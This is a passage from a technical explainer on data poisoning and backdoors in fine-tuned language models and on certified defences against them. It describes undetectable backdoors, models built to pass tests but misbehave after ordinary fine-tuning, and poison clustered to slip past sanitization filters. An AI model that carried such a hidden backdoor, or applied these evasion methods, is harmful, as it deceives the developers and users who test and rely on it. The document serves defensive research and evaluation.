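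This result applies to any classifier, assuming that unforgeable signatures exist and that the tester has limited computing power and can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Someone who could read the weights might notice the added check.

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a stronger result for a narrower class of models. For a learning method called random Fourier features, the attacker can hide a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. Even a tester who has all the weights and the training data cannot distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one, assuming that the continuous learning with errors problem is hard. They gave a similar construction for a simple network with one hidden layer, under a different hardness assumption.

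Neither theorem shows that a fine-tuning dataset could install such a backdoor, because the attacker in the proofs controls the training itself. The stronger result also doesn't cover transformers. But the theorems rule out a general test that could clear any model of backdoors by looking at its outputs. A developer that controls its own training and restricts only what customers upload is in a better position than one that accepts a finished model or adapter from someone else.

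### A compromised model that harmless data can activate

In the formula for W, θ₀ is the model before fine-tuning, and most evaluations assume that its developer was honest. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) dropped that assumption and produced models that behaved normally when tested but began to misbehave after an unsuspecting user fine-tuned them on ordinary data.

Gloaguen and colleagues simulated ordinary fine-tuning and trained the model to behave normally before it and misbehave after it. Their approach resembles TAR with the aim reversed. The misbehaviour persisted when the user's dataset, number of steps and training method changed.

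For such a model, filtering the fine-tuning data offers little protection, because the harmful behaviour doesn't come from the data. Testing the model after each fine-tuning run would help, but only if the tests covered the right behaviour. One planted behaviour was unsolicited advertising, which a test of compliance with dangerous requests would not detect.

### Can a failed search support a forecast?

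A search can still give statistical evidence if the evaluator draws datasets at random. Suppose 40 datasets drawn independently from the admissible set all score below 0.10. If 7.2% of the set scored 0.10 or higher, this would happen only about 5% of the time, since 0.928^40 ≈ 0.05. The evaluator can therefore be 95% confident that the share scoring 0.10 or higher is below 7.2%. But even a share that small could contain an enormous number of datasets, and an attacker would be looking for them.

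Another idea is to plot damage against the size of the search and extend the curve. Kuo and colleagues published figures that allow a rough test of this. They attacked models in up to 96 configurations and counted the attack on a request as successful if any configuration produced a harmful answer. Against SEAM on HarmBench, 5 random configurations succeeded on 22% of requests, 10 on 36% and 20 on 56%. If each further doubling also added 20 points, 96 configurations (about 2.3 doublings more) would succeed on 101% of requests. The actual figure was 93%. On another set of requests, BeaverTails, the same calculation predicts 68%, and the actual figure was 73%.

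Random search did fairly well for such a crude method, but when Kuo and colleagues chose the configurations by their success on a separate set of requests, five were enough to reach 90% on HarmBench. Someone who had measured only the random search would have expected 22% from an attacker with five tries. The curve therefore depends on the search method as well as the model.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a more principled forecast for prompts in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A developer might test thousands of prompts before release, while users will send many millions. For each test prompt, Jones and colleagues estimate the probability p that the model gives a particular harmful response, even if p is far too small for the response to appear in a few samples. They convert it to a score:

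s = −log(−log p)

Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for some kinds of tail, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above s falls in a straight line as s increases among the top scores. Extending the line predicts the highest p among many more prompts. Jones and colleagues reported useful forecasts for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested.

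To use the method on datasets, an evaluator would replace p with the damage score J after fine-tuning. Imagine that a developer fine-tunes a model on 1,000 datasets drawn at random and finds that a tenth of them score above 0.05 and a hundredth above 0.10. On the transformed scale these are −1.10 and −0.83, so each tenfold increase in rarity adds about 0.26. Extending the line gives these hypothetical values:

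| Share of datasets above the score | Damage score | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.05 | Measured |
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.17 | Forecast, with one run as a check |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.26 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.35 | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.45 | Forecast |

The developer would expect the worst of a million such datasets to score around 0.45, although nothing in its sample scored much above 0.17.

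This forecast depends on the rare datasets doing damage in the same way as the common ones. Suppose one dataset in 100,000 works by a different mechanism and scores 0.90. A sample of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of including one, so the developer would almost certainly still forecast 0.45, even though a million datasets would contain about ten of them.

The damage score also has to vary smoothly enough to show a trend. If nearly every dataset scores exactly zero because the judge counts only fully harmful answers, there is no tail to fit. A stand-in such as the model's probability of giving a harmful answer would help, and is close to what Jones and colleagues use for prompts. Collecting data points takes more compute for datasets than for prompts, because each one needs a fine-tuning run rather than a query to a finished model. The training procedure must also stay the same, or the forecast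 mixes several different curves.

The hardest condition to meet is that future datasets come from the same distribution as the sample. In the experiments by He and colleagues described earlier, a hundred carefully chosen Alpaca examples did far more damage than a hundred random ones from the same collection, and almost no random sample would resemble the chosen set. A provider of hosted fine-tuning could reasonably use this kind of forecast to estimate how much accidental damage its next million ordinary uploads might do, but it would need a different argument for a customer who is trying to cause harm.

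## For which models can the worst case be computed?

A provider of hosted fine-tuning that expects deliberately harmful uploads needs a bound that covers every admissible dataset. Researchers can compute such bounds for some simple models, such as a spam filter that adds up a weight for each word. In the best cases they also find an attack that nearly reaches the bound, so they know the worst case almost exactly. These results cover attacks that add some bad examples to a trusted dataset, and the damage measure is usually the model's error rate or loss.

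### A limit for every learning algorithm

One limit applies no matter how the model learns. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied a setting called malicious noise. Each training example is genuine with probability 1 − p, and with probability p an adversary supplies any example they like. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows everything the learning algorithm has done so far. Kearns and Li proved that no algorithm can guarantee an error rate below e once

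p ≥ e / (1 + e)

Solving for e shows that no algorithm can guarantee an error below p / (1 − p). If the adversary controls 3% of the examples, this limit is 0.03 / 0.97, or about 3.1%. The limit holds for any amount of data and computing power, as long as the rules the algorithm chooses between are not trivially alike.

The proof constructs two situations that look identical to the learner. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, restates it for a single source of examples. Suppose an adversary controls 3% of a spam filter's training data, 3.09% of uncorrupted emails are of one rare kind, and two candidate rules disagree only about whether that kind is spam. If it is spam, uncorrupted rare emails labelled "spam" make up 0.97 × 3.09%, or 3%, of the training data, and the adversary uses its 3% to add rare emails labelled "not spam". If the rare kind is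 not spam, the adversary does the reverse. The learner sees the same mixture in both cases, however much data it has, so it must guess, and a wrong guess means an error on 3.09% of uncorrupted emails.

The adversary succeeds by targeting a kind of input that is no more common in the genuine data than in the poison. A hidden trigger is an extreme case, because the genuine data contain no examples of it. This may partly explain why Souly and colleagues found that a roughly constant number of poisoned examples was enough, regardless of the amount of clean data.

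For malicious noise, the limit is also close to the actual worst case. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) notes that a learner can nearly achieve an error rate of p / (1 − p) by choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest training examples. This assumes that data is plentiful and that one of the rules fits the genuine data perfectly.

Random guessing can lower the error further. In the spam example, tossing a coin for each rare email gives an error of about 1.55% whichever rule is correct. Blanc proved that randomised predictions can in general approach half the limit for deterministic predictions, and earlier work had shown that no method can do better. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) gives the Kearns–Li threshold as 2e / (1 + 2e), which corresponds to the halved limit.

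Data poisoning can be somewhat worse than malicious noise. Diochnos points out that under malicious noise the adversary can corrupt only randomly selected examples, whereas a poisoner can choose them within a budget. If the adversary can replace any 3% of a finished dataset, the limit for non-random predictions doubles to about 6%, and Blanc puts the limit for randomised predictions at 4.5% when the learner does not know how the inputs are distributed. Random mistakes do far less harm, and algorithms can learn some kinds of rule accurately even when nearly half the labels are randomly wrong.

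### Turning the worst case into a game

A developer usually wants a bound for a particular dataset and training method. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) shows how to compute one for linear classifiers, which multiply each feature of an example by a weight and add up the results. It uses the hinge loss, which is zero when the classifier is right by a large enough margin and at least 1 when it is wrong, so a bound on the average loss also bounds the error rate.

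Poisoning can be modelled as a game between an attacker and a learner. The learner starts with a set C of n clean examples. The attacker sees C, knows the training method, and adds a set P of εn poisoned examples, so ε is the ratio of poisoned to clean examples. A filter removes every example outside an admissible region F, and the learner trains on the rest. The attacker wants the resulting weights θ̂ to have the highest possible loss on test data.

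This is the same two-level problem that makes it hard to search for damaging fine-tuning data. Steinhardt and colleagues simplify it in three steps.

The first step is to replace the test loss with the average loss on the clean training data. The two losses are close if the dataset is large and the training method keeps the weights small enough to prevent overfitting.

They then add the loss on the poisoned examples. A loss is never negative, so this can only raise the total:

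(1/n) L(θ̂; C) ≤ (1/n) L(θ̂; C ∪ P)

where L(θ; S) is the sum of the losses on the examples in S. The right-hand side is easier to work with because it is the quantity that the learner minimises.

Their last simplification is to assume that the filter deletes no clean examples, or none that matter much. The learner then trains on C and whatever poison lies inside F, and the worst case becomes

M = max over P in F of [min over θ of (1/n) L(θ; C ∪ P)]

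M bounds the worst test loss only approximately, because it uses the training loss in place of the test loss and does not account for deleted clean data.

M is still awkward to compute, because the attacker chooses the poison first and the learner responds. If the learner had to commit to weights first, the attacker could respond to them and do at least as well. Swapping the order therefore gives a value that is never lower than M, which is what an upper bound needs. It also makes the attacker's problem much simpler, because the most damaging response to fixed weights is εn copies of the single admissible example with the highest loss. For any weights θ, then,

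M ≤ U(θ) = (1/n) L(θ; C) + ε × (highest loss of any example in F)

Suppose some weights have an average clean loss of 0.10, and the worst admissible example has a loss of 2.0 under them. With ε = 0.03,

U = 0.10 + 0.03 × 2.0 = 0.16

No admissible poison can then leave the learner with a loss above 0.16, and we can establish this without training a model on poisoned data. The learner picks the weights with the lowest total loss, so its total cannot be higher than the total these weights would give. Other weights may give a tighter bound. If a second set has a clean loss of 0.11 but a worst-example loss of only 1.2, the bound falls to 0.146.

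Steinhardt and colleagues look for the best weights with an online algorithm, which improves its answer one round at a time. In each round, it finds the admissible example with the highest loss under the current weights, saves that example and records U. It then moves the weights in the direction that lowers U. After εn rounds, the lowest recorded U is the upper bound, and the saved examples form a complete poisoned dataset. Training on the clean data together with this dataset gives a lower bound on M.

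The gap between the two bounds is at most the algorithm's average regret, which measures how much higher its loss was per round than that of the best fixed weights in hindsight. For a convex loss, the average regret shrinks at least as fast as 1/√(εn), so the bounds nearly meet on large datasets. If training on the saved examples gave a loss of 0.140 in the example above, we would know that

0.140 ≤ M ≤ 0.146

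### How much the filter matters

Steinhardt and colleagues first tested an ideal filter that knows the true centre of each class. It deletes examples too far from the centre of their class, measured either by straight-line distance or along the line between the two centres. No real filter knows the true centres, but if an attacker can beat the ideal filter, a real one is unlikely to be safe.

With 30 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones, they certified an error of at most 7% for telling handwritten 1s from 7s, and at most 10% for telling dogs from fish. The strongest attack they tried caused at most 4% error on either task. Two simpler attacks, relabelling clean examples and a gradient search that seemed to get stuck, did less damage, so a team that relied on them would have underestimated the worst case.

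Text was much more vulnerable. On 25,000 IMDB reviews, the paired attack raised the error in judging whether a review was positive from 12% to 23% with only 3% poison, despite the ideal filter. The classifier used 89,527 different words as features, most of them irrelevant, which gave an attacker many ways to place harmful points inside the admissible region. The upper and lower bounds were also further apart for text, because the upper bound ignored the requirement that word counts be whole numbers. Enforcing that requirement takes too much computing.

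An error of 23% is consistent with the theoretical limit of 3.1%, because the learner that nearly achieves that limit picks the rule with the fewest mistakes and needs a rule that fits the clean data perfectly. The IMDB classifier already made errors on 12% of clean reviews, and it was trained by minimising the hinge loss, which lets one extreme example count for more than many ordinary ones.

The good results for images also depended on the ideal filter. When Steinhardt and colleagues used a filter that estimated the class centres from the poisoned data, 30% poison raised the error on handwritten digits from 1% to 40%, and on dogs and fish from 1% to 22%. The attacker's examples shifted the estimated centres, which moved the admissible region to include examples that the ideal filter would have deleted. With 5% poison or less, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify that both image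 tasks were safe.

In practice, people can only use filters that estimate what is normal from the data. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, designed attacks to get past five such filters, each of which removed the most unusual 5% of every class. With 3% poisoned data, the error of a spam classifier rose from 3% to 24%, and error on IMDB reviews rose from 12% to 29%. The older attacks they tested failed against the same filters, so a defender who had tried only those attacks would have thought the filters worked.

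Some of these filters fail because they look for isolated examples, and an attacker can place the poison in tight groups. An example with several close neighbours scores as normal on a filter that measures the distance to the nearest neighbours. The model is also more likely to fit examples in a group, so their loss need not be high. Koh and colleagues proved that, for the linear classifiers they studied and a fixed, convex admissible region, copies of two distinct examples, one from each class, can produce any model that a more varied set of the same size could. The proof allows fractional copies, so the result is not exact for real datasets.

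Koh and colleagues found that penalising large weights more heavily can make a model more vulnerable to poisoning, even though it limits the influence of any single example. This is because the model becomes less able to fit the few poisoned examples without changing its behaviour on the others.

A hosted fine-tuning service that deletes outliers could also miss harmful examples if the customer wrote the whole upload. Those examples would then be typical of the dataset, so a filter that compared examples only with one another would not single them out.

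### Computing the worst case exactly

The minimax bound is fairly quick to compute because it replaces the attacker's real problem with an easier one. The real problem is hard to solve even for logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) tried to solve it for an attacker who adds a fixed number of examples with fixed labels and chooses their features, in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*.

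Costa and colleagues use a penalty on large weights, which guarantees that training has exactly one solution, the point where the gradient is zero. They can therefore replace the training process with the equation "gradient = 0". This equation is still difficult to handle because it multiplies the poisoned features by the trained weights, and both are unknown. They rewrite the problem so that these products are its only non-convex part. A solver can then divide the possible values into smaller and smaller ranges and calculate a bound for each.

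On eight datasets, their formulation gave much tighter upper bounds than a more direct one in the same time. The solver still had difficulty proving that any attack was the worst possible. The attacker's problem remains non-convex even when a convex loss makes the learner's problem easy.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that does not need a convex loss. It writes the changes to the data, every training step and the final test as one large optimisation problem. Solving this problem finds the most damaging dataset in the admissible set and proves that no other dataset in the set does more damage. In the notation used for fine-tuning, the damage found is the exact value of W for one random seed and one order of the examples.

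The method can in principle handle neural networks and training that stops early, but Sosnin and colleagues achieved exact results only for small linear models, because the time needed to solve such problems can grow exponentially with their size. Other methods give up exactness to cover larger networks, and the next section covers whether they could work for language models.

### Which models can poison produce?

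Another approach starts with a harmful model and asks whether poisoned data could produce it. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, call a set of target weights w reachable if the poison can cancel the clean data's gradient there:

g(C) + ε g(P) = 0

Here g(C) and g(P) are the average gradients of the loss on the clean and poisoned examples, both calculated at w. If they do not cancel, training moves away from w instead of converging there.

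Whether cancellation is possible depends on how strong a gradient one example can have. In logistic regression, let t be the score that the target model gives an example, positive if the model agrees with the example's label and negative if it disagrees. The inner product of w with the example's gradient is

−t / (1 + e^t)

This can be arbitrarily large when t is very negative, but it never falls below about −0.28, which it reaches at t ≈ 1.28. If the clean data's inner product is positive, the poison has to supply a negative one of the same size, and each poisoned example can contribute at most 0.28. The attacker therefore needs

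ε ≥ ⟨w, g(C)⟩ / 0.28

where ⟨w, g(C)⟩ is the inner product of the target weights and the clean gradient. If it is 0.014, the threshold is 0.014 / 0.28 = 0.05, or 5%. With 10,000 clean examples, the attacker needs at least 500 poisoned ones. With 400, no choice of poison could make training settle at w, however extreme the examples were.

The threshold takes very little computing because it requires only the clean gradient at w and no training. Its value depends heavily on the loss function. In least-squares regression, which fits a line by minimising squared errors, a single example's gradient has no limit in either direction. Lu and colleagues show that an attacker who can use arbitrarily large values can then reach any target with any positive amount of poison.

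Two equally harmful models can have very different thresholds, so the threshold for one of them is not a bound on harm. Suppose a target model gets every clean example wrong, with a score of −1 each time. The inner product is about 0.73, so the attacker would need 2.6 poisoned examples for every clean one. Dividing all the weights by 100 gives a second model that classifies every example the same way, but with scores of −0.01. The inner product is then 0.005, and the attacker would need only 1.8% as many poisoned examples as clean ones. An attacker who wants errors and does not care about exact weights would choose the second model.

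The attacker can reach the smaller weights at that threshold only with poisoned examples more than a hundred times as extreme as the clean ones in the relevant direction. A simple limit on feature size would rule out such examples. This is another reason a useful bound has to specify which examples are admissible as well as how many.

The experiments by Lu and colleagues also show that an attacker can miss the target and still do nearly as much damage. They directly altered the weights of a logistic regression model that recognised handwritten digits with 92.4% accuracy, creating a target model whose accuracy was 70.9 percentage points lower. They estimated the threshold for reaching that target at 1.15 poisoned examples per clean one, and the threshold they could prove for ten classes is about a quarter of that. With 0.1 poisoned examples per clean one, well below both thresholds, their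 attack reduced accuracy by 63.8 points. When they restricted the poisoned pixels to the range found in clean images, the reduction was 26.8 points.

With 3% poison, an earlier attack had lowered the same model's accuracy by only 2.8 points, compared with 23.0 points for the new attack. A published lower bound on the damage had therefore been far below the worst case, even for one of the simplest models in use.

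### Which assumptions fail for a fine-tuned language model?

The minimax bound needs a convex loss because it assumes that training finds the weights with the lowest total loss. A language model's loss is not convex, so training may stop at weights with a much higher loss than the minimum, and U(θ) is then no longer an upper bound. Steinhardt and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that an attacker might steer training towards a bad solution. Their method could still produce attacks for such a model, but the damage from those attacks would be useful only as a lower bound on the worst case.

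The bound also assumes a fixed filter. A hosted service can provide one by screening uploads with a classifier that it trained beforehand, so that no customer's data can shift the filter's decision boundary. With open weights, however, the attacker can skip the filter. The calculation also requires the highest loss of any example that passes the filter. Finding that loss is a standard optimisation problem for a linear classifier with the filters above, but for a language model it means searching every text the filter would accept, and nobody has an exact method for that.

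Both the minimax bound and reachability rely on clean data that the attacker can't remove. In the minimax bound, the clean examples make up most of the loss that training minimises. In reachability, their gradient is what the poison has to cancel. Somebody who fine-tunes an open-weight model, or who writes a whole upload for a hosted service, chooses all the data. The clean term disappears from the reachability equation, leaving only

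g(P) = 0

Any weights that fit the attacker's dataset as well as possible satisfy this condition. The model's original safety-training examples don't help, because they are no longer part of the loss.

A hosted service can restore some of the resistance by adding its own safety examples to every customer's data. Qi and colleagues restored some by mixing in refusals. A reachability threshold might help to decide how many safety examples to add, but for neural networks Lu and colleagues prove only that reaching a target requires at least the threshold amount of poison, not that this amount is enough.

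Even where most of the data are clean, the bound may not cover the damage that matters, because it limits the loss only on new examples that resemble the clean ones. If the clean examples are ordinary customer-service questions, a model could have a loss below 0.16 and still comply with every request for help with a cyberattack, or misbehave whenever a trigger appears.

The remaining assumption is that training continues to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. Fine-tuning often stops long before that, and the ten-example attack on Llama took only five steps. A reachability threshold can show that training will not converge to a harmful model, but training might still pass through that model, and an attacker can stop there and keep the weights.

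When training stops early, the result also depends on the starting weights θ₀. A strictly convex loss has a single minimum, and training run to convergence reaches it from any starting point, so θ₀ appears in neither U(θ) nor the reachability threshold. In fine-tuning, θ₀ contains all the developer's safety work, so a bound that does not depend on θ₀ cannot show whether one released model is harder to corrupt than another.

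A developer could satisfy more of these assumptions by limiting what customers can train. The classifier for dogs and fish was a linear model trained on 2,048 features from a larger neural network whose weights stayed fixed. In a language model, the usual loss is also convex if training changes only the final layer, which turns the network's internal features into scores for each token. The developer could then assume that the attacker can choose any feature values within a certain distance, which would give a looser bound but avoid the search over texts. Low-rank adaptation would not keep the loss convex, because it trains two matrices that are multiplied together. The developer would also have to mix in enough trusted data and train to convergence, and customers could adapt the model much less.

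## Can certificates against poisoned data be applied to language models?

Some certificates require neither a convex loss nor training to convergence, so they could in principle cover ordinary fine-tuning of a language model. Researchers obtain them by training many models and letting them vote, by tracking every value the weights could take during training, or by adding enough noise that no single example matters much. All of these methods assume that the attacker changes a limited number of examples in a dataset written mostly by other people.

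### Splitting the data and taking a vote

The voting method, which Levine and Feizi introduced in 2020 as Deep Partition Aggregation, divides the training data into separate parts called shards. The developer trains one model on each shard, then at test time runs every model on the same question and takes the most common answer.

Each example belongs to only one shard, so an attacker who changes one example can affect only one model. The certificate assumes the worst about that model, namely that the attacker now controls its vote completely. Let V₁ be the number of votes for the winning answer and V₂ the number for the runner-up. The most efficient attack moves votes from the winner to the runner-up, and each moved vote narrows the gap by two. The winner therefore stays ahead after k changes if

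V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1

Suppose 51 models vote, with 35 choosing one answer, 10 choosing another and 6 scattered among the rest. The gap is 25, so k can be as high as 12. After 12 changes the result would be 23 to 22, and a thirteenth could make it 22 to 23.

This argument doesn't depend on the kind of model, its loss or how long training lasts, so it applies equally to a language model and a spam filter. It also holds when the data are already poisoned. If an attacker has poisoned 12 examples, the certificate shows that the vote gives the same answer it would have given without them.

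This is true even if the prompt contains a trigger, because the developer counts the votes on that exact prompt. But each certificate covers only one prompt, so wide margins on ordinary prompts give no guarantee for a trigger that nobody has tried.

The certificates also give an upper bound on W when damage is measured as the share of a fixed set of test prompts on which the answer changes. If 70% of the prompts have a certificate for k changes, no admissible dataset can change the answer on more than 30% of the prompts.

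### From single answers to running text

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extended the method to text. A language model writes one token at a time, so the models vote on the first token, add the winner to the text, and then vote on the next. Each vote on its own is like the one above.

The difficulty is that each model chooses its next token based on the text so far. If an attacker changes the second token, the models vote on the third using different text, and the votes counted for the original text no longer apply.

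A sequence's certificate is therefore only as strong as the weakest certificate among its tokens. Suppose the first three tokens have certificates for 12, 9 and 14 changes. An attacker who makes 9 changes cannot alter any of them, so each vote follows the expected text. With 10 changes, the second token might change, and the third token's certificate would then no longer apply, because it assumes the original second token. A long answer usually gets a weak certificate, because a single close vote weakens the certificate for the whole answer.

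Ghitu and Wicker call this property stability, meaning that no token changes. Stability is stricter than safety requires, since advice on cleaning a kitchen could begin with "You" or "To" without harm. They also define validity, which requires only that the attacker cannot make the models produce a particular harmful token or phrase.

Their algorithm for validity, Targeted Partition Aggregation, calculates how many votes an attacker would have to move to make a chosen token win. The attacker moves votes to the target from the leading token until it is level with the second, then from both until they are level with the third, and so on.

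Suppose 51 models cast 20 votes for token A, 17 for B, 11 for C and 3 for a harmful token. A leads B by 3 votes, so the stability certificate covers only one change. But an attacker would have to move 11 votes to make the harmful token win. Moving 7 from A and 4 from B leaves each with 13 and gives the harmful token 14. If the attacker moved only 10, the harmful token would have 13 and A and B would have at least 27 between them, so one of them would have at least 14. The validity certificate therefore covers 10 changes.

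The formula printed in the paper appears to return the target's final number of votes (14 in this example) instead of the number of votes the attacker has to move (11). The two agree only if the target starts with no votes. If the experiments used the printed formula, their validity results are too optimistic wherever some models had already voted for the harmful token.

### How much poison the votes could withstand

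The largest budgets came from a narrow task, choosing which software tool to use. Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 training examples covering 150 tools into 500 shards of 100. They fine-tuned a separate copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion weights, on each shard. In the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to redirect the models to a different valid tool call. That is close to the maximum that any vote among 500 models could withstand.

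The models chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% before fine-tuning. Ghitu and Wicker do not report the accuracy of a single model trained on all 50,000 examples, so it is unclear how much splitting the data reduced accuracy. A certificate also protects a model's choice equally whether or not that choice is correct.

One copy answered in 0.3 seconds, but 500 copies running in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds. Running them in parallel would bring the time back down but require far more hardware. Training only the last three layers of each copy made answers up to six times faster, but the median budget fell to 163 examples and accuracy to 54%.

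Free text was much harder to protect. For this test, Ghitu and Wicker split a public dataset of human preferences between pairs of answers into 20 shards. They trained three small models on it with direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely. Even a unanimous vote among 20 models can certify robustness to at most 9 changed examples. Each table cell gives results for 1, 5 and 9 changed examples, in that order.

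| What the certificate guarantees | OLMo-1B | Gemma2-2B | Qwen1.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token cannot change (simple vote) | 95% / 70% / 46% of prompts | 86% / 45% / 10% | 92% / 67% / 23% |
| First token cannot change (run-off vote) | 100% / 96% / 62% | 100% / 91% / 42% | 100% / 95% / 54% |
| Average number of opening tokens that cannot change (run-off vote) | 8.1 / 3.7 / 0.8 | 8.3 / 3.2 / 0.8 | 8.0 / 4.5 / 1.3 |
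| First token cannot become the harmful one | 100% / 99% / 55% | 100% / 99% / 26% | 100% / 96% / 39% |
| Average number of tokens before an attacker could induce the harmful answer | 20.8 / 19.3 / 9.2 | 20.5 / 18.5 / 8.2 | 25.4 / 21.8 / 8.6 |

The run-off adds a second round between the two leading tokens. This helps a lot, but with one changed example, the stability guarantee still covers only about eight tokens, or roughly half a sentence. The table lists the first token separately because it often determines whether the model refuses or complies.

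Validity guarantees reach further, and Ghitu and Wicker extend them again by considering 100 prompts together. An attacker has to affect all of them with the same few poisoned examples, and poison that works on one prompt may not work on another. With nine changes, this collective method certified the first token for at least 92% of prompts and gave an average horizon of at least 21 tokens. The guarantee is about the share of prompts that stay safe, so it doesn't establish that any particular prompt is safe.

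The paper concludes that supervised fine-tuning is substantially more secure than preference training, but it tested the two under different conditions. The supervised models chose among 150 tools and had 500 votes, while the preference-trained models wrote open-ended text and had 20. No training method could have come near a budget of 249 with only 20 votes.

Voting on whole phrases reduces the computation needed to check validity, because the developer doesn't have to prompt every model again at each token. With five-token phrases, the guarantees were similar to those for single tokens. They grew stronger later in the answers, partly because many models were by then giving the same standard refusal. Longer phrases would split the votes among many slightly different wordings and leave smaller margins.

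Voting may also help against attacks too large for any certificate. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned about 10% of the preference data so that a trigger question would make the model mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla. The attack succeeded 48.9% of the time on a single OLMo-1B model and 5.7% of the time on the 20-model vote. The poison must have reached nearly every shard, so the certificate cannot explain the improvement. Some of it may come from lighter training, since each of the 20 models trained for only 250 steps, against 5,000 for the single model.

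The certificate has two limits, however well the models agree. First, it needs at least 2k + 1 models to withstand k changes. Withstanding 1,000 changes, or 1% of a dataset of 100,000 examples, would therefore take 2,001 models, each trained on about 50 examples. Second, the certificate covers only the data that the developer split among the models. All the models start from the same pre-trained weights, and if somebody has tampered with those, every vote could be wrong.

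### Tracking every value the weights could take

Abstract Gradient Training uses a single model and calculates how far an attacker could have moved its weights. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method, and *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) extended it to data removal and to slower, more precise calculations.

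For every weight, the method keeps a lower and an upper limit that hold for all admissible datasets. Together these limits define a box Θ of possible models, and

W ≤ max over θ ∈ Θ of J(θ)

The right-hand side is a search over models instead of datasets, and established methods can compute an upper bound for it. The box also contains models that no dataset would produce, so the bound may be much too high, but never too low. Unlike the minimax bound, this bound accounts for the starting weights θ₀ and allows training to stop early.

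One update shows how the box grows. In this example, a weight starts at 1.000, the learning rate is 0.1, and the five examples in the batch have gradients of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.1 for this weight. The average gradient is 0.1, so ordinary training moves the weight to 0.990.

Now let the attacker replace one example with anything at all. The new example could have a gradient of any size, so the training procedure has to clip every gradient, in this case to between −0.5 and 0.5. The attacker gets the highest average by replacing one of the −0.1 gradients with 0.5:

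(0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.22

Replacing the 0.4 with −0.5 gives the lowest:

(0.2 + 0.1 − 0.1 − 0.1 − 0.5) / 5 = −0.08

After the update, the weight must lie between 1 − 0.1 × 0.22 = 0.978 and 1 + 0.1 × 0.08 = 1.008.

At the next step even the clean examples have uncertain gradients, because gradients depend on the weights. The method passes the weight ranges forwards through the network to bound its outputs, then backwards to bound each gradient. Suppose the average gradient of the next batch, poison included, must lie between −0.10 and 0.25. The weight's lower limit becomes 0.978 − 0.025 = 0.953 and its upper limit becomes 1.008 + 0.010 = 1.018.

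The range can never shrink, because the method always pairs the lowest weight with the highest gradient and the highest weight with the lowest gradient. Real training might pull the weight back towards the same value whatever the attacker did, but the range would not reflect this. The method also treats each weight separately, as if the attacker could replace a different example for every weight. The poisoning budget applies to each batch, so the method allows for an attacker who uses the full budget in every batch.

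In the later paper, Sosnin and colleagues measure the resulting looseness on a classifier with ten weights and 128 training points, where the attacker may flip one label. There are so few possible poisoned datasets that they could train on every one and check. The interval method took 2.2 seconds and produced ranges with a total width of 339.7. Solving the whole training run as one exact optimisation problem took 54 minutes and gave a total width of 15.3, so the interval ranges were 22 times as wide as necessary.

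Results on larger networks depended on favourable conditions. Sosnin and colleagues fine-tuned the final layers of a small network to tell normal retinal scans from abnormal ones, using batches of 6,000. When the attacker could only change labels, about 600 wrong labels per batch lowered the guaranteed accuracy to that of the network before fine-tuning. They also bounded the error of a network that predicts steering angles, but again they trained only the last few layers and allowed only limited changes to the labels.

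On handwritten digits with flipped labels, a vote among 3,000 models gave stronger guarantees than Abstract Gradient Training at every budget tested, but it took about 20 hours instead of a few seconds.

The obstacles to using this method on a language model are large, but mostly matters of degree. The bounds weaken as networks get wider and especially as they get deeper. Useful guarantees often need bigger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual. The ranges are also particularly loose for multi-class cross-entropy, the loss that language models normally train on, with every token in the vocabulary as a separate class.

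The experiment closest to language modelling trained a small network to classify film reviews from features that GPT-2, an early language model, had already computed. A hosted service that lets customers train only a small classifier of this kind could plausibly use the method now.

### Differential privacy as a limit on poisoning

Computer scientists developed differential privacy to hide whether any one person's record is in a dataset. A training procedure with this property uses randomness, so the same data can produce different models. As Sosnin and colleagues define it, for any two datasets A and B that differ in one record, and any set of outcomes S,

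P(outcome in S after training on A) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome in S after training on B) + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ allows for a small probability of failure. Take δ = 0 for now.

Swapping one record can therefore multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. To turn this into a bound on poisoning, imagine changing a clean dataset into a poisoned one record by record. Each change multiplies the limit by e^ε again, so after k changes

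P(outcome after poisoning) ≤ e^(kε) × P(outcome with clean data)

Suppose clean training produces a model with some harmful behaviour with probability 0.0001, and ε = 0.5. If the attacker changes 10 records, that probability can grow by a factor of at most e⁵, or about 148, to 1.5%. With 30 records the factor is e¹⁵, or about 3.3 million, so the limit is far above 1 and excludes nothing. The limit first exceeds 1 at 19 records.

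A non-zero δ makes the bound slightly worse. With δ = 0.000001 and 10 changed records, it would add about 0.02 percentage points.

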